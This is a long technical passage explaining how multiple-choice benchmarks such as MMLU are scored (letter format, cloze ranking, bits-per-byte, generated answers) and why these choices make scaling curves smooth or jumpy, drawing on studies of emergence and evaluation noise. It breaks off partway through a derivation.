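# Bits-per-byte, multiple-choice accuracy and the effect of evaluation format on scaling curves

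## How language models are scored on multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a handful of options and one correct answer. Developers use these benchmarks to find out what a language model has learned, and they usually report accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the model chooses the correct option. Accuracy depends not only on the model but also on how the evaluator presents the question and what the evaluator counts as the model's choice. These decisions affect accuracy enough to change the shape of a scaling curve.

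*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard, reports how OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored on the same questions under two methods during one training run. When the model had to supply the letter of the correct option, its accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing until training had covered about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then rose. When the evaluators instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer texts, accuracy was informative from early in training and levelled off later. The model had therefore already learned something relevant to the questions while its letter answers were still no better than random guessing.

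### Base models, checkpoints and MMLU

OLMo-7B-0424 is a base model, meaning its developers trained it only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Given some text, called the prompt, a base model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes two ways to get a test answer from these probabilities. The evaluator can compare the probabilities of particular continuations, or generate text by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the prompt and running the model again. The probability of a continuation several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Evaluators add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying, and the sum is called the log-likelihood.

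During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and score them. A scaling curve plots scores against the amount of training data, the size of the model or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models, examines benchmark scores for models trained with 10^18 to 10^25 operations.

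The benchmark in most of these plots is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to test what models learn from their training text. Students collected the questions by hand from freely available sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The 57 subjects run from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues report 14,079 test questions, but Gu and colleagues count 14,042, the number evaluators still use in 2026. Every question has four options. The prompt normally opens with five solved questions from the same subject to show the task to a base model, which has no instructions to go by.

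The subjects vary widely in size. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted 91 questions in college physics and 1,534 in professional law after some filtering. A plain average over questions therefore gives more weight to law, so Gu and colleagues average over subjects instead, though they found that this rarely makes a big difference.

Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, the chance level. The chance level is 50% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% accuracy for non-specialists recruited online and estimated 89.8% for experts. Good open base models now score much closer to the expert estimate than to the non-specialist score. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scores between 71% and 84% in the letter format,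 depending on the group of subjects. However, its developers had to make their decisions about training data with far smaller models, which tend to score at chance in the letter format.

### One question, four procedures

A grade-school science question that Gu and colleagues take from the ARC-Easy benchmark shows how the procedures differ. The question is what Earth's core is mainly made of, and the choices are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The probabilities below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

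In the letter format, the prompt contains the question, the four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The evaluator looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose A gets 0.20, B gets 0.25, C gets 0.30 and D gets 0.20. The model's answer is then C, magma, which is wrong. The evaluator ignores the remaining 0.05, which is spread over all the other tokens in the vocabulary, and this can inflate a model's score. In an example from Hugging Face, the most probable next token was the word "Zygote", but the model got the point because the correct letter was more probable than the other three.

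In cloze ranking, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but no options. The evaluator appends "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn, computes the probability of each as a continuation, and picks the most probable, usually after correcting for length because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If magma gets 1/8, iron 1/16, and basalt and quartz much less, the evaluator again picks magma, and the question again counts as wrong. Implementations vary slightly. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, of the question and option together and picks the option with the lowest.

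Bits-per-byte (BPB) uses the same prompt without options but scores only the correct answer. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "iron", divided by the word's length in bytes. If that probability is 1/16, the score is 4 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. Lower scores are better. Because the calculation ignores basalt, magma and quartz, the benchmark is in effect a list of questions with their answers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) scores all 14,042 MMLU questions this way, with five worked examples in each prompt.

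The fourth procedure is to let the model write an answer and check whether it matches the expected one, perhaps after a program has cleaned up the output. The expected answer is the letter B if the prompt includes the options and the word "iron" if it doesn't. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, used generated letters because many commercial models, including Claude 3, did not provide token probabilities. Generation can also fail in ways that looking up probabilities can't. The "Zygote" model would get no credit here, and Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. Generation suits instruction-tuned models better than base models, so *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark covering more than 100 languages, uses generated answers for the former and cloze scoring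 for the latter.

### What the prompt shows and how the score counts

The four procedures differ in two separate ways. The prompt may or may not include the answer options, and each question may be scored either as right or wrong or with a number that can change by small amounts.

| Procedure | Options in the prompt | What the evaluator examines | Score per question | Usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
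| Letter format | Yes, with letters | Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Right or wrong | MCF, MC |
| Cloze ranking | No | Probability of each option's text | Right or wrong | CF, RC |
| Bits-per-byte of the correct answer | No | Probability of the correct text only | Continuous | BPB, sometimes grouped under RC |
| Generated answer | Either | Text that the model writes | Right or wrong | Exact match, generation |

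The effect of the second decision is easiest to see over several checkpoints. Suppose the probability of "iron", the correct answer, rises from 1/64 to 1/16 to 1/4 while that of "magma" stays at 1/8. BPB falls from 1.5 to 1.0 to 0.5, but under cloze ranking the model is wrong at the first two checkpoints and right at the third. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model whose probability for the correct answer rises steadily gains no accuracy until that answer overtakes the others.

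Papers often compare letter accuracy with BPB directly, which changes both the question format and the type of score, so it is unclear which change smoothed the curve. Gu and colleagues' two lines for OLMo-7B-0424 are both accuracies, so a continuous score cannot explain the difference between them. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also compared accuracies under two formats in *IronLLM*, a report on a compact model for robots and vehicles. They trained two models from scratch and plotted both on MMLU and two Chinese benchmarks. The two curves were smooth and clearly separated under cloze ranking, but under the letter format they fluctuated near 25% and kept crossing, so a developer could not have told which run was going better.

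Even the move from letters to cloze ranking makes two changes, hiding the options and scoring words instead of a label. Qian and colleagues include a hybrid format that separates these changes. Its prompt lists the options without labels, and the evaluator scores their full texts. An early version of a widely used evaluation program incidentally did something similar, showing the lettered options but scoring the whole answer, letter and text together. Hugging Face compared that version with the original letter scoring. GPT-NeoX-20B rose from 26.2% with letters to 33.3% with full answers, and Falcon-7B from 25.4% to 35.0%. LLaMA-65B fell from 63.6% to 48.8%, below Falcon-40B, which it had beaten comfortably on letters. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring method. But the weak models rose well above chance with the options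 in view, which suggests that they had more trouble with the letter than with seeing the wrong answers.

Evaluators can also use a continuous score when the prompt shows the options, for example by recording the probability of the letter B. Qian and colleagues treat prompt and score as independent settings. Their possible scores include accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and that answer's share of the probability among the options. They report that six Norwegian models with two billion parameters each, identical except for their training data, ranked in largely reverse order under two setups. One setup used cloze ranking with accuracy, and the other used the letter format with answer probability. The model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 ranked first under one and last under the other. The setups also differed in how they corrected for length and averaged across tasks,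 so the reversal can't be attributed to format and score alone.

Papers label the two formats inconsistently. MCF (multiple-choice formulation) and MC both mean the letter format. CF (completion or cloze formulation) and RC mean the format without options. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two on 22 models, calls them "symbol-based" and "cloze-style". RC mainly describes the prompt and gives little information about the score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses "RC format accuracy" for cloze ranking, while *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* puts its BPB results in a column headed RC.

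Papers often report a score without naming the format. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, both described as 25-shot (25 worked examples in the prompt). One was 78.6%, using answer letters, and the other was 60.2%, using cloze ranking. Under their own standard, they run both formats and report the better score, which is sensible for ranking finished models of different strengths. It is less suitable for a scaling curve, because the curve would switch from one format to the other partway along.

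### Why developers draw scaling curves

Developers most often train small models because they cannot afford to train a full-sized model on every recipe they are considering, such as different mixtures of web pages, code and academic papers. They usually train a small model on each candidate and choose the recipe whose model does best. For Olmo 3, the largest such experiments used one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 32 billion parameters and nearly six trillion tokens for the final models.

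Small models can help choose between training recipes only if their scores reflect real differences between the recipes. A common check is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of recipes that the small models put in the same order as the large ones. Truong and colleagues compute it on a public collection of models at 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures, which make 300 pairs. If every small model scores 25%, the ranking is noise and decision accuracy should be about one half. To address this problem, the Olmo 3 team kept two sets of benchmarks, one scored by BPB for small experiments and one scored mainly by accuracy and similar measures for models large enough to do well on it.

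Developers also extend the curves to forecast a larger model's score before training it. The traditional method, as Truong and colleagues describe it, uses training compute to predict loss on the benchmark (BPB in their paper), then uses that loss to predict accuracy. A curve that stays flat and then jumps is a poor basis for forecasting because the flat part contains hardly any information about where the jump will come.

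The third, more contentious use is to decide whether an ability appears gradually or all at once. In an early example, Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on MMLU in the letter format. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. One natural interpretation is that knowledge of law, medicine and history appears somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

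Cloze scores make that reading doubtful. In Gu and colleagues' results, Pythia-1B, an open model with fewer than half the parameters of the smallest GPT-3 in the test, gets 31.1% on MMLU under cloze ranking. The first OLMo-7B gets 40.5%, while Mai and Liang recorded 29.5% for OLMo-7B when it had to write the letter. These results show that a model can score close to chance when it has to write the letter and well above chance when the answers themselves are ranked. They don't show what GPT-3's smaller versions would have scored, because the models are different and the prompts differ somewhat.

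## How bits-per-byte is calculated and why its curve is smooth

Bits-per-byte gives each question a continuous score, unlike cloze ranking. Papers apply its simple formula in slightly different ways, which can change the result considerably.

### From token probabilities to bits per byte

If the correct answer takes up B bytes and has n tokens with probabilities p1 to pn, each computed given the question and the earlier tokens, then

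BPB = −(log2 p1 + log2 p2 + ... + log2 pn) / B

A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, a token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10. The unit comes from data compression. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a competition to build compact language models, describes BPB as the number of bits per byte that a compression program would need to encode the text using the model's predictions.

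Training software usually reports the average loss per token in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) converts this loss to BPB by dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) to get bits, then multiplying by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of bytes. For example, a loss of 2 nats per token on text with four bytes per token is 0.72 BPB.

Some papers don't convert to bits. *HoloByte* (2026) reports nats per byte, so its figures are 31% lower than they would be in bits. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines bits-per-byte as the negative log-likelihood divided by the length in bytes, without giving the base of the logarithm. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same number, so it can't change the order of two models or the shape of a curve, but it does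 matter when comparing scores from different papers.

A less obvious difference is whether the byte count includes the space before the answer. A space normally separates "Answer:" from the answer, and many tokenizers attach it to the word that follows. If the space counts, "iron" has five bytes instead of four, and its 4 bits give 0.8 BPB instead of 1.0. The arithmetic test in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* counts the space. Its answers are short whole numbers, so counting the space lowers the score considerably, by half for a one-digit answer. The definition in *Olmo 3*, taken from a 2020 paper by Gao and colleagues, divides by the bytes in the "answer string", which may or may not include the space.

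### Why the length is in bytes

The loss is divided by bytes rather than tokens because two tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) can cut the same answer into different numbers of tokens. "Crystallization" has 15 letters and therefore 15 bytes. Suppose one model's tokenizer treats it as a single token, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.125. Another model's tokenizer splits it into "crystal", "liz" and "ation", and that model assigns each piece a probability of 0.5. Both models assign the whole word the same probability, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.125. Yet the loss per token is 3 bits for the first model and 1 bit for the second, so the second looks three times better. Dividing the total loss of 3 bits by 15 bytes gives 0.2 BPB for both.

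Real tokenizers differ by less than this, but by enough to change rankings. For their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, Taylor and McCoy measured perplexity, here the exponential of the average loss per token, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. Mixtral 8x7B appeared better than Gemma 3 27B, with a lower perplexity (4.10 against 4.74). When Taylor and McCoy divided each model's total loss by Llama 3's token count instead of the model's own, the order reversed, with Mixtral at 4.99 and Gemma at 4.90. Dividing by bytes would produce the same order, because the byte count is also the same for every model.

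Some tokenizers alter the text slightly, so turning the tokens back into text gives a different byte count. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, therefore counts the bytes in the original text. Training programs also insert special tokens, for example to mark the start of a document. nanochat, an open-source program for training small models, leaves these out of both the loss and the byte count.

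A model's BPB can depend on its tokenizer, although papers often describe the metric as tokenizer-independent. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) justifies that description by arguing that the total information in a test text is the same however one divides it. But BPB is calculated from the model's total loss on the text, which can change with the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) compares BPE, the standard tokenization method, with SuperBPE, a variant whose tokens can span several words, and reports that BPB favours one over the other even when the models are untrained.

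An untrained model gives about the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its loss is about 10 bits per token with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 13 bits with one of 8,192. According to *Parameter Golf*, tokens average about 2.4 bytes with the smaller vocabulary and 3.7 with the larger. The untrained models would therefore score about 4.2 and 3.5 BPB, although neither has learned anything.

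BPB can also be inaccurate because a model can usually produce the same word through several sequences of tokens. The model's full probability for the word is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, but evaluators normally score only the one that the tokenizer produces, because computing the sum takes a lot of computation. The measured loss on a word can therefore be too high, but never too low.

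BPB puts models with different tokenizers on the same scale, but the tokenizer still affects how well each model performs. Bhagia and colleagues are more cautious than most and say only that BPB reduces the tokenizer's impact. This remaining effect is a small problem for most scaling curves, because developers usually use the same tokenizer for every model on the curve.

### Averaging over a benchmark

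To combine the scores of many answers, evaluators can either average each answer's bits-per-byte or divide the total bits by the total bytes. Suppose one answer has a loss of 4 bits over 4 bytes and another has 10 bits over 50 bytes. Their separate scores are 1.0 and 0.2, which average to 0.6. Dividing the total of 14 bits by the total of 54 bytes gives 0.26.

Averaging per question gives every question the same weight, while pooling gives more weight to long answers. The choice can change which model is ahead. Suppose a second model has a loss of 2 bits on the short answer and 14 bits on the long one. Its per-question average of 0.39 is better than the first model's 0.6, but its pooled score of 0.30 is worse than the first model's 0.26.

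nanochat pools its scores on general text, and the arithmetic test mentioned above also pools its answers. Bhagia and colleagues define the loss separately for each problem. An average per question is more exposed to very short answers, since a one-byte answer with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10 BPB and can outweigh several ordinary questions.

Long words can also lower the score, because loss is spread unevenly within a text. In models that predict one byte at a time, Wang and colleagues found that many bytes had almost no loss and that the large losses were concentrated near the boundaries of word-like chunks. Once a model has the first few letters of "crystallization", the rest add bytes to the denominator but few bits to the total.

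### Answers and general text

The same formula can score every token in a whole document, and Wang and colleagues apply it this way to 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. On a benchmark, the formula is applied only to the answer's tokens. In an example Bhagia and colleagues give from HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, the model is given a description of a woman trying to wash a dog, but the evaluator scores only the correct continuation, in which the dog gets wet and runs away again.

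A model can improve on general text without improving on a particular kind of answer. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* includes results for ordinary models with 135 million, 350 million and one billion parameters, each trained on more text than the last. Perplexity on web pages fell from 32.4 for the smallest model to 25.2 for the middle one, but both scored 2.46 BPB on the arithmetic test, where the models complete sums with two to ten numbers. Only the largest model improved on that score, to 2.03.

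### The 2024 compression study

Across a wide range of models, however, loss on general text is closely related to benchmark scores. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they collected 98 to 131 million characters of related text (web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, respectively). They chose the newest text available, from 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They measured bits per character, which is almost the same as bits per byte for English and code, and gave every model the same amount of context.

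Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall (−1 would be a perfect line), −0.935 for knowledge, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics. The mathematics figure excludes three Qwen models that Huang and colleagues suspected had been trained on benchmark questions.

For MMLU alone, the correlation under cloze ranking was −0.89 with web text and −0.93 with textbooks. It was much weaker in the letter format, at about −0.66, calculated from the scores Huang and colleagues published for 19 general-purpose models. With letters, Yi-6B scored 64.0%, slightly above the 63.6% of LLaMA-65B, a model ten times its size. But LLaMA-65B predicted the web text considerably better, and it led by 51.4% to 45.8% under cloze ranking.

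Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting, since developers can raise letter scores by adding multiple-choice questions to the training data. This could explain why the Yi and Qwen models scored almost 20 points higher with letters than under cloze ranking. It doesn't explain why Falcon-7B dropped from 41.9% under cloze ranking to 27.7% with letters, close to chance. A more complete explanation is that letter scores also depend on a model's ability to handle the format, and that ability varied a lot among these models.

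The study is limited as evidence about scaling curves. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models because the scores of weaker models were too noisy, but developers most need an alternative to accuracy for those weaker models. The correlation was also much weaker when the text did not suit the benchmark, such as when they compared mathematics scores with results on web pages, or knowledge scores with results on code. And larger models tend to do better on both measures, so a correlation across models of very different sizes is not surprising.

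A later experiment by Wang and colleagues found that a model with lower BPB can be less accurate than a model with a different design. They compared models that read bytes with models that read ordinary tokens, at sizes from 200 million to three billion parameters. The byte models had lower BPB on general text at the same size. They then trained versions of the token models that run the text through their layers four times. This closed most of the BPB gap. These versions still had higher BPB than the byte models, but they were more accurate on a set of 21 question-answering tasks at every size tested. A small difference in general-text BPB between two designs is therefore weak evidence about which will answer more questions correctly.

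### Why the curve tends to be smooth

BPB on the correct answer can improve long before a model gets the question right. The three ordinary models from the arithmetic example scored 1.347, 1.173 and 1.023 BPB on MMLU, from smallest to largest, while their letter accuracy stayed between 25.0% and 26.4%. For a 20-byte answer, those averages would mean that the probability of the correct text rose about 90-fold, from about one in 130 million for the smallest model to one in 1.4 million for the largest. Even the largest model would still be very unlikely to write that answer.

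The logarithm makes small changes in low probabilities visible. A rise from one in two million to one in a million would be too small to notice on a plot of the probability itself, but it reduces the loss by 1 bit, the same as a rise from 1/4 to 1/2.

Unlike accuracy, BPB has no chance floor. It starts at several bits per byte in an untrained model and can fall from the beginning of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports BPB on 19 benchmarks for this reason.

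BPB doesn't depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, and the model doesn't have to connect an answer with a letter. The question doesn't even need options. *Olmo 3* also uses BPB for mathematics and coding problems that have a reference answer, because small models solve hardly any of them. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that BPB brought the largest improvements on tasks like these.

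BPB is also close to what training directly reduces, which is the model's average next-token loss over an enormous amount of text. This average usually falls gradually. The loss on a benchmark answer is the same kind of quantity, measured on a much smaller and more specialized sample.

### The power law for loss

Researchers usually describe the fall in loss with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 for general text:

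L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers choose the other five numbers to fit their results (B no longer stands for a byte count). The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the training data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

Wang and colleagues fitted a version of this formula directly to BPB on general text, replacing N with training compute per token and tokens with bytes. For their standard token models, β was about 0.49, so doubling the data cuts the second term by 29%. Each further doubling cuts what remains of that term by another 29%, so the curve flattens gradually and has no jumps.

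The fitted value of E is at best a rough estimate of how much of the text no model could predict. Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to eight training methods, using the same test documents, and E ranged from 0.815 to 0.874 BPB. The unpredictability of the documents doesn't depend on how a model is trained, so an exact measure of it would have been the same for all eight methods.

No theory guarantees that the same formula works for the loss on benchmark answers. Bhagia and colleagues assumed that it would and tested this. The formula fitted their 16 small models to within about 1% on average for each of eight benchmarks, though the errors were larger when they extended it to bigger models. They had already excluded BoolQ and Winogrande because performance on them did not improve steadily with scale, so the close fit applies to benchmarks where improvement was already fairly steady.

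The formula can fail because training lowers the average loss over all the text, and exam answers are a tiny part of that text. The average can fall while the loss on one kind of answer stays the same, as happened on the arithmetic test between 135 and 350 million parameters.

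## How wrong options and right-or-wrong scoring make accuracy irregular

Accuracy often stalls, jumps or falls while bits-per-byte improves steadily, even though evaluators compute both from the same kind of probabilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) breaks the accuracy calculation into steps and measures how closely each step's result follows training compute.

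### The steps from likelihood to accuracy

The calculation starts, like that of BPB, with the log-likelihood of the correct option, log p(correct). Exponentiating it gives the probability itself:

p(correct) = exp(log p(correct))

This step loses no information and never changes the order of two models. The evaluator then divides by the total probability of all k options:

share(correct) = p(correct) / [p(option 1) + ... + p(option k)]

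The distractors enter the calculation here. In the letter format the options in this formula are the letters, and in cloze ranking they are the answer texts. Accuracy then depends only on which share is the largest:

accuracy = 1 if share(correct) is the largest share, otherwise 0

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is a continuous alternative. It adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and a perfect answer, which would have a share of 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others:

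Brier = (1 − share(correct))² + the sum of share(wrong)² over the wrong options

Lower is better. A perfect answer scores 0, and a model that divides its probability evenly among four options scores 0.75.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question at three checkpoints, with these invented probabilities:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
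| Probability of the best distractor | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Probability of each other distractor | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct answer, in bits | 5.64 | 4.64 | 3.64 |
| Correct answer's share | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each time the correct answer's probability doubles, the loss falls by exactly one bit. For a four-byte answer, BPB would fall from 1.41 to 1.16 to 0.91. Yet the model gets the question right, then wrong, then right again, because the best distractor's probability first grows fivefold and then by only 40%.

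The Brier score does not fix this. It gets worse at the second checkpoint, and at the third it is still worse than at the first, although the correct answer is four times as probable and still has half of the total probability across the options. Three distractors split the other half at the first checkpoint, while a single distractor has nearly all of it at the third, and the Brier score penalizes that concentration.

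With four options, the model is therefore always right if the correct answer's share is above one half, and always wrong if it is below one quarter, because some other option then has a larger share. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is split among the distractors. A share of 0.4 is enough if the three distractors have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5.

### How much each step weakens the link with compute

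Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) with up to 13 billion parameters. They grouped the models into series, some containing models of different sizes and others containing checkpoints of one model during training. The twelve benchmarks included ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA, RACE and MMLU. They analysed each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. For each question and each series, they computed the correlation between training compute and the score on that question. A correlation of 1 means the score always rises with compute.

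On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 in every model family tested when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Using the probability instead changed nothing, since it puts the models in the same order. Using the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the answer options cut the figure to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

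The comparison with the distractors causes the fall from 90% to 40%. Right-or-wrong scoring can't have caused it, because the score is still continuous at that point. Schaeffer and colleagues found similar patterns on the other benchmarks. The correlations weakened in the expected order in at least 82.4% of combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic by Pearson's measure, which is based on how closely the data fit a straight line. The figures were 85.6% and 90.4% by the Spearman and Kendall measures, which are based on rankings.

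The extra drop for accuracy is harder to interpret, because a score with only two values can't follow compute closely even when models improve steadily. Suppose only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly. This is consistent with steady improvement, but the rank correlation between compute and score is only 0.58, because the other seven models are tied. Part of the drop therefore comes from scoring a single question as right or wrong, and averaging over many questions reduces this effect.

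The study also can't separate the letter format from cloze ranking. Schaeffer and colleagues ran each benchmark with the default settings of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program, and don't say which benchmarks use letters. The formulas are the same for both formats, but the size of the effect could well differ. For instance, if a model puts nearly all its probability on the four letters, dividing the correct letter's probability by their total changes it very little.

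On several benchmarks, the probabilities of the wrong options tended to rise with compute, along with that of the correct answer. One would expect this if a model is learning what kind of answer a question needs. Once it has learned that Earth's core must be made of some material, "iron" and "magma" both become more probable. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability on the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they leave open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

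### When averaging over questions produces a smooth curve

Developers plot average accuracy over a whole benchmark, which removes some of the irregularity of individual questions. Suppose each question has a single crossing point, the amount of compute above which the model ranks the correct answer above every distractor. Benchmark accuracy at any amount of compute is then the percentage of questions whose crossing points the model has passed. If most crossing points lie in a middle range, with fewer at either end, accuracy follows a smooth S-curve, even though each question switches abruptly from wrong to right.

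Accuracy rises smoothly only if the crossing points are spread out. Suppose a model gets 250 of 1,000 questions right by luck from the start. If the crossing points for the other 750 are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale across a thousandfold range of compute, accuracy rises by 25 points with each tenfold increase. If they all lie within one doubling of compute, accuracy goes from 25% to 100% within that doubling. The loss on each answer could fall just as smoothly in both cases. Crossing points are likely to cluster when many questions depend on the same skill, and connecting an option with its letter is a likely example of such a skill.

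Questions can also cross more than once, as in the table. If they do so independently, the gains and losses partly cancel and the curve shows the net gain. Unrelated fluctuations on thousands of questions largely cancel, so Schaeffer and colleagues overstate the effect of noise when they say that movements of probability among wrong options do not average out. But they are right that accuracy is not a linear function of these movements, so average probabilities are not enough to work it out. Suppose a benchmark has two questions and the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 on both. If the best distractor has 0.2 on both, accuracy is 100%. If it has 0.05 on one and 0.35 on the other, its average is still 0.2, but accuracy is 50%.

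### Questions that get worse before they get better

Averaging fails in a different way when scores on groups of questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. They scored each question by the squared gap between 1 and the correct answer's share of the probability, negated so that higher is better. This variant of the Brier score ignores how the distractors divide the rest. They measured a question's difficulty by its average score among models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly where MMLU accuracy begins to climb.

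Performance on the easiest questions rose with compute, then fell, then rose steadily. On the hardest questions, it fell and then rose. Below the threshold, these changes roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat. Performance on the easy questions began its second rise near the threshold. Beyond that point, performance on easy and hard questions improved together, so the overall score climbed suddenly.

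Wu and Lo give examples from three sizes of Pythia. One easy question is which product is made from cacao seeds. The share of the correct answer, chocolate, was 0.37 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.71 for the 160-million model and 0.32 for the one-billion model. A hard question is how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. The share of the correct answer, 7, was 0.17, 0.04 and 0.08 for the same three models.

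For the hard questions, Wu and Lo adopt an explanation from earlier work on tasks where larger models do worse. A hard question may contain an easier one that leads to a wrong answer. One MMLU question is about where heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four, and gave 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the negation. A model that has learned some physics but fails to process the "doesn't" will do worse than one that picks at random. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which the error on test data falls, rises and falls again as models grow. They draw this as an analogy and did not test it as a cause.

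They found versions of the pattern on five other tasks, all from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors. The five included arithmetic and questions in Persian. They did not find it on ARC, HellaSwag or a test of understanding stories, where performance improved steadily on most groups of questions, so the pattern is not a general property of multiple-choice questions.

The shape of the curve also depends on the score. Plain accuracy on the hardest questions fell to almost 0%, well below chance, and stayed there, so the recovery was no longer visible. When Wu and Lo used the correct answer's probability without dividing by the total for all options, the declines on the arithmetic and Persian tasks disappeared, because that probability had fallen only relative to the distractors. On MMLU, however, this score was still flat below the threshold and rose sharply above it.

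The sorting method may exaggerate the pattern. Wu and Lo labelled questions easy or hard using the same small models whose performance they then plotted. Suppose these models have learned nothing that helps them answer a set of questions, but share arbitrary biases toward certain options, and that these biases are strongest in mid-sized models. Questions where the favoured option happens to be correct would be labelled easy and show a hump, while the others would be labelled hard and show a dip. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would test this.

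If the pattern is real, it could help developers predict a rise in accuracy. Wu and Lo divided the questions into three groups by difficulty, fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups using only models below the threshold, averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, but a standard S-curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. However, they located the threshold by looking at the full results, and they chose the curves' flexibility to suit shapes they had already seen. With an earlier cutoff for the data used to fit the curves, one of their two settings no longer captured the trend on MMLU.

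### The argument that sudden abilities are artefacts of the metric

These findings bear on a dispute that began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). That paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric.

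Their argument starts from a smooth loss. If the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the probability of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

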